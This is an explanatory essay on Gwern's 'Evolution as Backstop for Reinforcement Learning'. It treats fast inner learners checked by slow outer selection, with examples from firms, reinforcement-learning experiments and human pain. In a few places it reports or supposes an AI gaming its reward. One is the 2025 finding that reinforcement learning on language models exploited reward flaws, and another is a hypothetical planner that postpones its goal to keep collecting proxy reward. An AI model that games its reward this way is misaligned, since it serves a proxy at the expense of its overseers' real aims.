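# Gwern's "Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning" and nested optimization loops

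## The essay's claim that slow selection keeps fast learning in check

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen, proposes that markets, living bodies and some machine-learning systems share a structure in which a fast process does most of the learning and a slower selection process limits how far it can go wrong. The "decision theory" directory on Branwen's website lists the essay under 2018, and he has since added references to papers from as late as 2023. He lists his subjects as AI, psychology and statistics. In his introduction to an interview with Branwen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him as one of the first people to foresee how much language models would gain from size.

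The essay takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and changes its behaviour to collect more. A chess program might get one point for a win and nothing for a defeat. Researchers often reverse the sign and call the number a loss, which the learner tries to reduce. The hard part is credit assignment, working out which of many earlier decisions caused a result. The point at the end of a forty-move game does not show which move won it. Credit assignment affects sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per trial, because a player who can trace a defeat to one bad exchange learns more from it than a player who knows only that the game was lost.

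Gwern argues that many systems learn on two or more levels. The faster inner loop learns or plans within one lifetime, game or firm. It has plenty of feedback and uses it efficiently, but the feedback is a proxy, such as a sales target or a points total, and pursuing it can lead to bad outcomes. The slower outer loop selects or adjusts the inner learner according to final results such as death, bankruptcy or the number of offspring. It is inefficient, since a whole life or company may yield a single data point, but it works on ground truth, the result that ultimately matters. The outer loop therefore first shapes the inner one and then acts as a backstop, removing learners whose proxy goals have led to results that are too poor. Gwern begins with firms and also applies the scheme to game-playing programs and human pain.

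### Why markets consist of planners

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if competitive markets allocate resources so well. A company gives its staff orders instead of buying each hour of work at auction. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because people have to find partners, negotiate and write contracts. Gwern merges this explanation with the principal-agent problem, the risk that a person hired to act for someone else acts for himself. He adds that a market "is a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers that people have to think up. A company can put its cleaning out to tender, but the winning contractor still decides who cleans which floor and when, without holding an auction among the cleaners.

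In *Organizations and Markets*, Herbert Simon (1991) imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the economy through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the landscape would be green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the visitor would be surprised to hear the natives speak of a market economy. Simon drew a different lesson from this than Gwern does. Naidu, in *What Simon Says*, presents the paper as a departure from economists' habit of explaining organisations by optimisation and efficiency. Simon instead explained them by authority, loyalty and group identity.

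If planning works inside a firm, could it work for a whole economy? Economists argued over this for decades in the socialist calculation debate. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich gave planners linear programming, a method for finding the quantities that maximise a weighted total of outputs, given limits on labour, materials and machines. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out what it would take to apply this method to a whole economy. With the best algorithms known to him, the number of arithmetic steps needed to guarantee a solution grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Commercial software of the time could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes, which matches one estimate of the number of distinct products in the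 Soviet economy of 1983. But a plan must also account for where products are, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger would take about a thousand years.

That figure is an upper bound, and Shalizi considers whether some special structure in the problem could improve on it. Every part of the economy needs scarce labour, so the economy can't be split into independent parts, which would be the most obvious approach. A planner could split it anyway and ignore most of the connections. Each processor would then be "something very much like a firm", with its size set by how much it can compute, and prices would give it some information about what the others were doing.

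This answers Coase's question in terms of computing power, so the answer changes as computers improve. Gwern points out that technology companies already routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables. If computing power were the only obstacle, firms could keep absorbing the market until one plan covered the whole economy, which is roughly what the socialist writers Cockshott and Cottrell propose.

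His reason for doubting it concerns the goal of the plan. Someone has to choose the weights, and managers lie to planners about what their factories can do, which Shalizi thinks mathematics has no good way to fix. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) covers *Red Plenty*, the Francis Spufford novel about Soviet planning that prompted Shalizi's essay. It gives the standard example of a factory judged by the number of items it makes, which does better to make ten million defective items than 9,999,999 excellent ones. (The review reports that the novel treats misallocation between factories as the larger Soviet problem.) If the target is bad, a faster computer just reaches it sooner. Private companies also chase bad targets, such as daily user counts, but they must eventually make a profit or close.

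### One bit for a billion decisions

Gwern asks the reader to imagine running a business with bankruptcy as the only feedback. Over the years the company makes millions or billions of decisions about premises, hiring and advertising, and then it either survives or fails. That outcome provides only one bit of information, so it can't show whether a failure was due to the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad.

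If a thousand yes-or-no policies are each as likely to be right as wrong, finding all the right answers takes a thousand bits. Each company's fate gives at most one bit, so an observer who saw only bankruptcies would need the fates of at least a thousand companies on average, even if luck played no part. Real owners don't learn this way, because companies also have monthly accounts, complaints and a share price, which the inner loop uses. The example isolates what bankruptcy contributes by itself.

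Selection works without credit assignment. Companies make different decisions, some companies fail, and good decisions become more common among the survivors even if nobody knows why. Gwern defends tying executives' pay to the share price for the same reason. No list of rules captures a chief executive's job, so owners pay for results and accept that they will sometimes pay for luck.

"Ground truth" is therefore correct on average, not necessarily in each case. In a footnote Gwern likens evolution to Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging many random trials. The average is close to right, though any one trial may be far off. Suppose that 40 per cent of well-run companies and 60 per cent of badly run ones fail within a decade, and that the two kinds are equally common. The odds that a failed company was badly run are then only three to two. That is a useful signal over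 thousands of companies, but close to useless for the shareholders of one.

Averaging also helps only when luck doesn't consistently favor some competitors. If governments rescue badly run companies, more bankruptcies only make the wrong answer more precise. Gwern gives a cultural example of misdirected selection. Peoples of the Americas learned to treat maize so that it nourished them properly, which admirers of tradition often credit to selection between groups. Those peoples later suffered enormous losses to epidemics and conquest, for reasons unrelated to how they prepared maize.

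### Why selection among firms produces so little evolution

Gwern says that centuries of crude selection have not produced superb companies, because evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and corporations have only the first two. A surviving bacterium makes near-exact copies of itself, but a division that leaves its parent company may share none of the parent's strengths. An acquired firm keeps its old character, and a company often fails to copy even itself from one decade to the next. He thinks that, new technology aside, the average corporation is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago. He gives no measurement for this, and setting technology aside excludes much of what companies learn.

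The argument about copying is stronger, and the Price equation makes it exact. Gwern appeals to the equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, without working an example. Let z be a trait, here efficiency. Let w be the number of successors a firm leaves, and Δz the difference between a successor and its parent. Then:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

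The covariance in the first term measures selection and is positive when more efficient firms leave more successors. The second term is the average copying error, weighted toward firms with more successors.

Suppose half the firms have efficiency z = 10 and leave w = 1.1 successors each, while the other half have z = 8 and leave w = 0.9. Mean efficiency is 9 and the mean number of successors is 1. The average of w times z is (11 + 7.2) / 2 = 9.1, so the covariance is 9.1 − 9 = 0.1. With perfect copying, mean efficiency rises by 0.1, to 9.1. If each successor is instead 0.2 less efficient than its parent, the second term is −0.2, the total is −0.1, and the mean falls to 8.9, even though the more efficient firms still leave more successors. Any copying loss above 0.1 lowers the mean. Even with perfect copying, progress slows as the less efficient firms disappear and leave less variation to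 select on, and the mean cannot rise above 10 until somebody invents something better.

Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack*, which Gwern's essay links to, describes a similar two-layer process but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Companies write rules that reward useful work over office politics, competition favours companies with better rules, and so internal politics should improve over time. Alexander hedges this, but the mechanism requires that other companies can copy a successful company's policies. His example is the car industry, where by his account American manufacturers adopted Japanese methods after losing customers to Japanese companies for decades. He and Gwern therefore disagree about the size of the second term, and economists have evidence on it.

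Differences in efficiency persist. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2011) reports that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. An experiment in India, described in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), shows one reason why. Randomly chosen plants in large textile firms received free consulting on standard management practices, and their productivity rose 17 per cent in the first year. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, and turnover among managers was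 one of the most common explanations. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. This pattern is what Gwern's argument predicts, though the sample was only seventeen firms in one industry.

Evidence from American retailing is harder to reconcile with Gwern's view. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, found that nearly all the sector's growth in labour productivity came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. New branches of national chains displacing single-shop businesses contributed disproportionately. A chain replicates when it opens a branch, with manuals and trained managers in place of DNA. Gwern sees little copying because he looks at whole corporations rather than their branches, where copying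 is common. The evidence fits the view that firms evolve slowly, mostly by copying internally, better than his flat statement that they do not evolve.

The covariance term also has weaknesses. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated producers' output quantities from their prices and found that demand for a producer's goods affected its survival more than technical efficiency did. Profit is the market's ground truth, and it depends only partly on making things well. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that hiring by American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity in recent decades. In a passage that Gwern quotes in a footnote, Simon goes further, saying that his work with Yuji Ijiri suggested that organisations may grow mainly through simple chance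 processes, with efficiency contributing little, in which case a firm's size is poor evidence of its merit.

Making selection stricter would not always fix this. Alexander imagines animals that need three mutations to get a working eye. Each mutation makes the animal need a little more food, and none helps until all three are present. Under perfect competition the first mutant always dies, so eyes never appear, but under looser competition a few lineages with only some of the mutations survive long enough to get the rest. A reader replied beneath the post that real evolution can go in hundreds of thousands of directions, and that leniency alone does not guide it toward the right one. Both points apply to firms, since an investor who funds ten years of losses may get a new industry or may only lose money.

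### Taking the outer loop away

Near the end of the essay, Gwern says that an economy without the outer loss ends up like the Soviet Union, where planning continues but nothing removes plans with the wrong goal. He thinks the amount of outer constraint a system needs depends on how good the inner optimisation is, how faithfully the units copy themselves and how accurately selection picks among them, so he does not conclude that more market is always better. Reliance on the outer loop can and should shrink as planning improves, but it should not reach zero while the inner loop's optimum differs from the true one.

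If the same plan were best for both a company's internal targets and its final result, and its planners could find that plan, bankruptcies would be pure waste. When the best plans differ, better planning makes the result worse past a certain point, because a strong optimiser fully pursues the wrong target. But this mismatch alone does not justify an outer loop. Suppose a mistaken target costs an economy 10 per cent of its output, and business failures recover 3 of those 10 points but destroy 5 through abandoned factories and lost skills. The economy would then be better off without those failures. Gwern's rule therefore also needs the assumption that selection is accurate enough, and does little enough damage, to produce a net gain. His own remarks about arbitrary bankruptcies imply that this assumption can fail.

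Gwern suggests that corporations may begin to replicate precisely as they turn more of their operations into software, which copies exactly. In the worked example, the copying loss would then fall from 0.2 towards zero. Once it dropped below 0.1, the same selection that had been too weak to stop the decline would start to raise mean efficiency.

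## Machine learning with two loops

Researchers can already copy a machine learning system exactly. They can also switch off one loop and see what changes, which nobody can do with an economy. In its discussion of AI, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* first ranks methods by how much of the path from decision to result they trace, then turns to systems that nest one kind of learning inside another.

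### From final scores to causes

Evolution strategies are at the bottom of the ranking because they use nothing but the final score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights). The method starts from parameters θ, makes n copies and adds a different random change, σε, to each. Every copy plays a whole game and gets a score F. Then:

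new θ = θ + α × (1 / nσ) × sum of (F × ε)

σ sets the size of the random changes, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single parameter and σ is 1. One copy raises the parameter by 1 and scores 12, and another lowers it by 1 and scores 8. The sum is 12 − 8 = 4, dividing by two copies gives 2, and the parameter rises by 2α. The method doesn't use any information about which moves earned the extra points.

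REINFORCE, an older algorithm, uses the individual moves but rates each one only by the result of the game. Gwern illustrates it with a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote for the video game Pong. Suppose the program plays 100 games of 200 frames each, choosing up or down in every frame, and wins 12. REINFORCE makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely. To do this, it uses backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affected each decision. A good return in frame 50 therefore counts as a mistake if the program misses the ball in frame 150. But good returns are slightly more common in won games, so the errors average out over many games. Karpathy's program needed about 200,000 games (he counts each point as a game) and three nights on a laptop to become slightly better than the built-in opponent.

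PILCO, an algorithm from 2011, also models the environment. It learns to predict what each action will do, then uses those predictions to calculate how a change to the controller would alter the total reward. Gwern compares it with methods like REINFORCE on cart-pole, a task in which a program pushes a cart back and forth to control a hinged pole. PILCO can solve the task in as few as 10 attempts, while the other methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. He notes that PILCO's calculations require too much computation for problems much harder than this, so these numbers can't be compared with the ones for Pong. The obstacle was PILCO's particular statistical model, since by 2019 DeepMind's MuZero was using a learned neural model to plan in Go and Atari games.

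Gwern says that even REINFORCE's limited tracing of causes cuts the data needed by a factor of 3 to 10 compared with evolution strategies, and by more on harder problems. The original results, from Salimans and colleagues, are less uniform. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C, a more refined relative of REINFORCE. Given a billion frames per game against A3C's 320 million, they did better in 23 games and worse in 28. Salimans and colleagues also compared them with TRPO, another relative of REINFORCE, on six simulated control tasks. To reach TRPO's final level, evolution strategies needed seven to eight times as much data on hopping and walking, but between 0.3 and 1.2 times as much on the other four tasks. On all six, they needed less data than TRPO to get a quarter of the way to that level.

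Evolution strategies are cruder than REINFORCE, but they may outperform it in very long tasks with delayed results because they ignore individual moves. REINFORCE explores by adding randomness to every action, so the variance of its estimates grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game. Evolution strategies add randomness once, to the parameters, so the corresponding variance doesn't depend on length.

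In all these comparisons, both kinds of method also maximise the same game score. The comparisons therefore provide evidence about whether selection by results is slow, but not about whether it is more trustworthy than a learner pursuing a proxy, since neither method uses a proxy.

### Learning how to learn in a maze

Meta-learning puts one of these learners inside another. Gwern's example is a T-shaped maze whose reward occasionally switches between the left and right arms. A network that learns only the average value of each arm learns that they are equal, so it chooses at random or always goes the same way. A recurrent network can do better because it carries a memory from one attempt to the next. The outer loop slowly adjusts the network's parameters over many mazes. Within a single maze, the parameters can stay fixed while the memory tracks recent failures.

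Some invented numbers show what the network has to learn. Suppose the correct arm pays on 80 per cent of visits, the other arm never pays, and the reward changes sides with a probability of 5 per cent before each attempt. The network has just found a reward on the left, so the chance that it is still there is 95 per cent. If the next visit to the left fails, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives:

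0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.79

Even after allowing for another possible change of side, the left still has a 76 per cent chance, so the network should try it again. After a second failure the chance drops to about 40 per cent, so the network should go right. The rule "change sides after two failures" thus gives the same answer as the full calculation with almost no computation. The two differ if the first visit to the right also fails. Under the full calculation, the network should then go straight back to the left, while under the simple rule it would wait for another failure.

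Gwern describes this as amortised computation. An ideal agent would consider every possible sequence of future choices and observations before each move, which soon becomes impossible. Training spreads the computation over many mazes and produces a rule that approximates the ideal one but takes little compute to run. If nothing rewards good performance across mazes, he expects the network either to overfit to one of them or to learn a poor average response.

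A rule learned this way suits the mazes the network was trained on. If the reward began to change sides after every visit, the two-failure rule would do badly, and a network with fixed parameters might be unable to learn a better one. The inner loop's rule would be outdated, even though both loops would still optimize the same rewards.

### Thirty agents playing capture the flag

In the experiment that fits Gwern's scheme most closely, the two loops had different goals. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent sees only what a player would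 see on the screen and takes 4,500 actions per game, so a win or a loss gives very little information about whether any one action was good.

The agents therefore learned from 13 kinds of event within the game, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) or letting the opponents score. Each of the 30 agents had its own table, w, giving the value of every event. The inner loop used reinforcement learning to increase

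J_inner = expected sum over the game of γᵗ × w(event at time t)

where γ was 0.99, so that later rewards counted for slightly less. The outer loop adjusted w, along with settings such as the learning rate, to increase

J_outer = probability that the agent's team wins, once the agent has learned from w

The program estimated this probability from the results of training matches. From time to time it compared two agents and, if one was clearly weaker, replaced its network, table and settings with those of the stronger one. Random changes of 20 per cent up or down then kept the population varied. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

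Forty people with experience of such games played against the trained agents. On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only a quarter of their games. But they learned to beat the agents reliably on a single unchanging map by studying the agents' preferred routes and coordinating to avoid them.

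Jaderberg and colleagues also trained two kinds of agent by self-play without the outer loop. The first received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned nothing. The second was rewarded with Quake's standard points, which include 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up. It improved but levelled off below strong human players. Both results fit Gwern's argument, because winning, the true goal, gave too little feedback to learn from, and the points, a fixed proxy for winning, improved the agents only up to a point.

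It is harder to say how much of the final success came from selection. A separate test used "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, which these agents had not practised:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | 9 |
| Population with standard points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a memory working at two speeds | 37 |

The new memory design added 14 flags, compared with 9 from evolved rewards. The first step, from 9 to 14, combines the effect of selecting learning settings with the benefit of playing with and against varied agents. Also, Fetch measures navigation and teamwork rather than winning.

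The outer loop also had a lot of help. The researchers decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and a change of 20 per cent can't turn a reward into a penalty, so selection only adjusted the sizes of 13 values whose signs were already right. Selection also passed on everything the winning agent had learned, whereas children don't inherit the skills their parents learned. Both differences would make this outer loop much faster than natural selection.

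Gwern predicts that without selection on wins, the agents might drift into playing for themselves or adopt tactics that earn points early but lose the match. The self-play agents levelled off, but the experiment doesn't show that either problem was the cause. A direct test of the backstop would take agents with evolved rewards, stop selecting on wins, and check whether their play got worse. None of the published comparisons did this.

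The evolved rewards also changed during training. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. The most useful proxy seems to have depended on how good the agents already were.

### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had stated the general problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), which Jaderberg and colleagues cite. Let F be a measure of fitness that applies to an agent's whole life, and let R be the reward from which the agent learns. The optimal reward is then

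R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from R, and E averages over the environments in which it might find itself. The agent itself never has to observe F. In one of their simulations fitness counted only the time a creature spent without hunger, but the creature couldn't eat while thirsty. The rewards that produced the fittest creatures also paid them for not being thirsty.

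A reward like this helps a slow learner, and Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that it can also make up for limited planning. For example, suppose a creature plans three steps ahead and the food is ten steps away. If only food earns a reward, every plan it can consider is worth zero, so it has no reason to move toward the food. If each step toward the food also earns 0.1, walking straight ahead is worth 0.3, more than any other plan, and the creature soon reaches the food. The best R for this creature therefore differs from F, and the creature would starve if R were changed to match F.

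That complicates Gwern's picture, in which the gap between inner and outer goals is mainly a danger for the outer loop to contain. Part of the gap exists because it helps, but whether it helps depends on the planner. Suppose the same creature plans 100 steps ahead, food is worth 1, and eating ends the trip. Going straight to the food earns 2 points in all, while taking 55 steps forward and 45 back, with the meal on the last step, earns 6.5. If the creature makes a new 100-step plan after every move, it can put off the meal forever. Better planning has made a helpful proxy harmful, and the outer loop now has to find a new reward. Gwern thinks reliance on the outer loop can shrink as the inner loop improves, but in this case it would have to grow first.

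Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, went further than either group by letting a reward signal evolve without a score set by a designer. Their simulated creatures lived among plants and predators, and either survived and reproduced or died. Each inherited one network that evaluated how good its situation was and another that chose its actions. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and the creature learned by adjusting the action network according to whether the evaluation rose or fell. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that could do only one.

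Learning can also protect inherited faults from selection, an effect called shielding. Suppose some creatures are born with a tendency to approach predators. Without learning, 20 per cent of them survive, compared with 80 per cent of the rest, and the fault soon disappears. If most creatures learn to keep away within their first few moves, the figures might be 78 and 80 per cent. The covariance in the Price equation between the inherited trait and the number of offspring is then almost zero. The fault can spread by chance and cause harm later, when circumstances make it harder to learn to avoid predators. A good inner loop can therefore weaken the outer one while both appear to be working well.

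### Outer loops since 2025

The Quake agents inherited learned skills, so they can't show what selection contributes when every generation has to learn afresh. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested that case. Each network in a generation trained briefly, and selection favoured those that performed best afterwards, but their offspring inherited the weights from before the training, with small random changes. The task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. An ordinary network needed on average 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one produced by 4,000 generations of selection needed 148.

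The evolved networks showed no sign of this before training. Their error at that stage had stayed level or risen over the generations. On a pole-balancing task, networks evolved in the same way kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. Selection had improved their ability to learn without improving their performance before training, which is how Gwern says evolution shapes a brain.

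This improvement took a lot of computation. With 100 networks, 100 passes per network and 4,000 generations, the outer loop used 40 million passes through the data. It saved each later learner about 1,450 passes, so it would take about 28,000 learners to make up for the passes used. Midler and Pan Vazquez also tested learning speed on the same task they had used for selection, so the result doesn't establish that such networks learn new tasks faster.

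An outer loop can be less wasteful than this. *disco rl* (2025), by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a computer-discovered learning rule, with results published in *Nature*. A separate network, the meta-network, defined the loss used to train a large population of game-playing agents. The researchers measured how well the agents performed, then calculated how to change the meta-network so that agents learning from it would do better. They trained the meta-network on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule also worked well for new agents in kinds of games that weren't used to discover it. Adding more varied games to the training improved the rule.

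This outer loop assigns credit by tracing performance back through the agents' learning to the meta-network's parameters, whereas natural selection would try variants and keep the winners. An outer loop therefore doesn't have to be blind, although this method takes a lot of computation. The finished rule trains new agents without further correction from outside. The experiment is strong evidence that an outer loop can design a good learner, but little evidence that it can rescue one that has gone wrong, which is the other job Gwern gives it.

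Evolution strategies have done much better than their place in the ranking suggests. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters. The models had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models tested. They raised one three-billion-parameter model from 10 to 60.5 per cent correct, compared with 32.5 per cent for the best reinforcement-learning result. The researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model but used the same evolution-strategy settings for all of them.

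They also report that evolution strategies needed less data than reinforcement learning, which reverses the order in Gwern's essay. The population was only 30, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. One likely reason is that these models had already learned most of what they needed from ordinary training on text, so a fairly simple adjustment was enough. Salimans and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the difficulty of the problem matters more to evolution strategies than the number of parameters. Another likely reason is that it is hard to tell in reinforcement learning which words in a long answer made it right. Evolution strategies avoid that problem by scoring the whole model, which also suits some goals that are awkward to break into parts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its training goal depends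 on how a model's answer to a question fits with its separate answer about its own knowledge.

So selection by results is not always slower. Qiu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models behaving reasonably. Their explanation is that evolution strategies raise the average score of a cluster of slightly different models, so a trick that works for only one of them gains little. Gwern trusts the outer loop for a different reason, which is that it selects on the outcome that ultimately matters. But here both methods maximised the same imperfect reward, and a trick that worked across the whole cluster would still have raised the score.

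## Pain as a signal that plans cannot switch off

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern explains firms and game-playing agents with two levels of learning, but he needs three to explain human pain. He asks why an injury hurts instead of merely providing information. A driver can weigh a temperature warning against being late and ignore it. But pain keeps interrupting a person long after they have understood it, and chronic pain can last for years without protecting anything.

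Gwern argues that people plan too badly to rely on warnings alone. Someone who wants to impress his friends by jumping off a roof can easily talk himself out of worrying about a fracture. He can't remove pain from his planning in the same way, though he can decide that something else matters more. People make that decision whenever they go to the gym or get vaccinated. But the pain continues, so if the expected reward never comes, they eventually drop the plan and revise the beliefs that led to it.

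Gwern says that pain acts as an outer loss only because it is painful. The sensation of where and how the body hurts is an input to planning, which is the inner loop, and painfulness is the outer check on that planning. Evolution is outside both loops and built the pain system by selecting for survival and reproduction. Painfulness is therefore ground truth only relative to a person's plans. It is a proxy for survival and can be wrong.

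Ezequiel Morsella imagined in 2005 a nervous system without this conflict, in which running across hot sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do. Gwern asks what happens if the sand is hotter than expected, or there is no water. The runner's pleasure comes from the plan, so he keeps going until he collapses. A separate pain signal could stop him. Suppose water is worth 100 points, it is ten steps away, and each step causes 2 points of pain. Going on makes sense if the chance of finding water is above 20 per cent. If his burns deepen and each step causes 5 points of pain, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. This can give him a reason to stop even if he has learned nothing new about the water. But a separate process that reduced his pleasure as his skin burned could also stop him, so the example supports making the signal independent of the plan more than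 making it unpleasant.

### Pain that does not hurt

Gwern separates three properties of a state: whether it includes a sensation of pain, whether it is unpleasant, and whether it is useful. He offers examples of all eight combinations, some of them tentative:

| Pain sensation | Unpleasant | Useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary injury |
| Yes | Yes | No | Chronic pain |
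| Yes | No | Yes | Morphine given after pain begins; lobotomy |
| Yes | No | No | Pain asymbolia |
| No | Yes | Yes | A stroke patient's response to heat |
| No | Yes | No | Itches; awareness under anaesthesia |
| No | No | Yes | Adrenaline in combat |
| No | No | No | Nerves deadened by leprosy or diabetes |

How useful a state is depends partly on the circumstances. Not minding pain may do little harm in a hospital, where other people look after the wound, but a lot of harm at home.

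People born without normal pain show the danger most clearly. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two infants with damaged tongues and lips and ulcers on their corneas. Gwern quotes the surgeon Paul Brand on a girl called Tanya, who felt only a tingling when she burned herself or bit a finger, and rather enjoyed it. She didn't limp on a twisted ankle or shift her weight while standing, and by age 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Her case is directly relevant to Gwern's question because her nerves did send a signal, but it wasn't unpleasant.

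People with milder pain insensitivity suffer less harm. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* reports on six members of one family, the Marsilis in Gwern's essay, who can use broken limbs without pain and often notice burns only by sight. They still feel headaches and lower back pain. Jo Cameron, the Scottish woman whom Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, needed a new hip at 65 although the badly worn joint had never hurt. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning. But her wounds healed quickly, and she had reached 65 without anything like Tanya's injuries. She is also forgetful, possibly because of her mutations, so she differs from other people in more than her response to pain.

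People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, recognise pain but don't react to it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Gwern would expect this if painfulness is what protects people. But the patients also failed to react properly to threatening gestures, and five ignored verbal threats. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, compare two explanations. The philosopher Nikola Grahek held that these patients had kept the sensory part of pain but lost the part that motivates. Klein thinks they no longer care about their bodies, so they have no reason to act on a pain signal that is still intact. If Klein is right, asymbolia doesn't show what happens when painfulness alone disappears.

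The evidence is also thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of the condition. Berthier and colleagues linked it to damage in the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody had replicated this finding, and describes a patient with damage to both insulas who still responded emotionally to pain.

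Patients who receive morphine after pain has begun sometimes say that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it, and lobotomy patients say much the same. Klein and Duval warn that people on powerful opiates rarely introspect accurately. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner and colleagues, 1999) describes the reverse case, a 57-year-old man whose skin was heated with a laser after he had a stroke. By Gwern's account, the man described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in his arm but rejected words such as "burning" and "slight pain". He is only one patient, but his case suggests that the brain can produce unpleasantness that carries very little information.

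### Brand's gloves and socks

Brand spent years trying to build artificial pain for people whose nerves no longer worked. His team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings, because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again.

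The second failure is more informative than the first. The shocks were unpleasant enough that patients wanted to avoid them, but they could do so without avoiding the danger. A useful pain signal therefore has to be hard to remove as well as unpleasant. Brand's account is the closest thing in the essay to an experiment on Gwern's claim, but it is an anecdote with no counts or comparison group, and people who had already lived without pain may have found the devices especially annoying.

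In June 2020 telotortium (2020) posted the essay to the forum Hacker News as *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher*. One reader was surprised that it never used the word "nociception", the biological term for the body's low-level detection of and response to damage. The reader proposed that damage leads to nociception, then pain, then behaviour. Anaesthetised patients show nociceptive responses, though it seems odd to say they are in pain. Gwern replied that the word "assumes its conclusion" and that he would need the whole essay to explain it. He treated the word as a name for behaviour, though the reader had said it was not one. The distinction between nociception and pain would have helped him, since Brand's first devices supplied something like nociception without the pain.

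The same reader suggested that a person who understood the world well enough might manage without pain. Brand's patients are evidence against this, because they carried on even when a device warned them of danger.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Could evolution have used smaller pleasures instead of pain? In a 2014 paper that Gwern quotes, Brian Tomasik considers an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, T, and never receives a reward above zero. Adding a constant c to every reward r gives:

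sum of (r + c) = (sum of r) + cT

The extra term is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's best behaviour doesn't change, even if c is large enough to make every reward positive.

This works only if the agent can't affect T. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of -1 and the episode ends at the exit, so the best plan is to leave by the shortest route. If the designer adds 2 to every step, each step gives a reward of 1, and an agent with no time limit should stay inside forever. To restore the original behaviour, the designer would also have to give the agent 2 per step after it left, with later rewards slightly discounted so that the totals stay finite. When an agent can end the episode, the position of zero on the scale matters because zero is the reward it receives afterwards.

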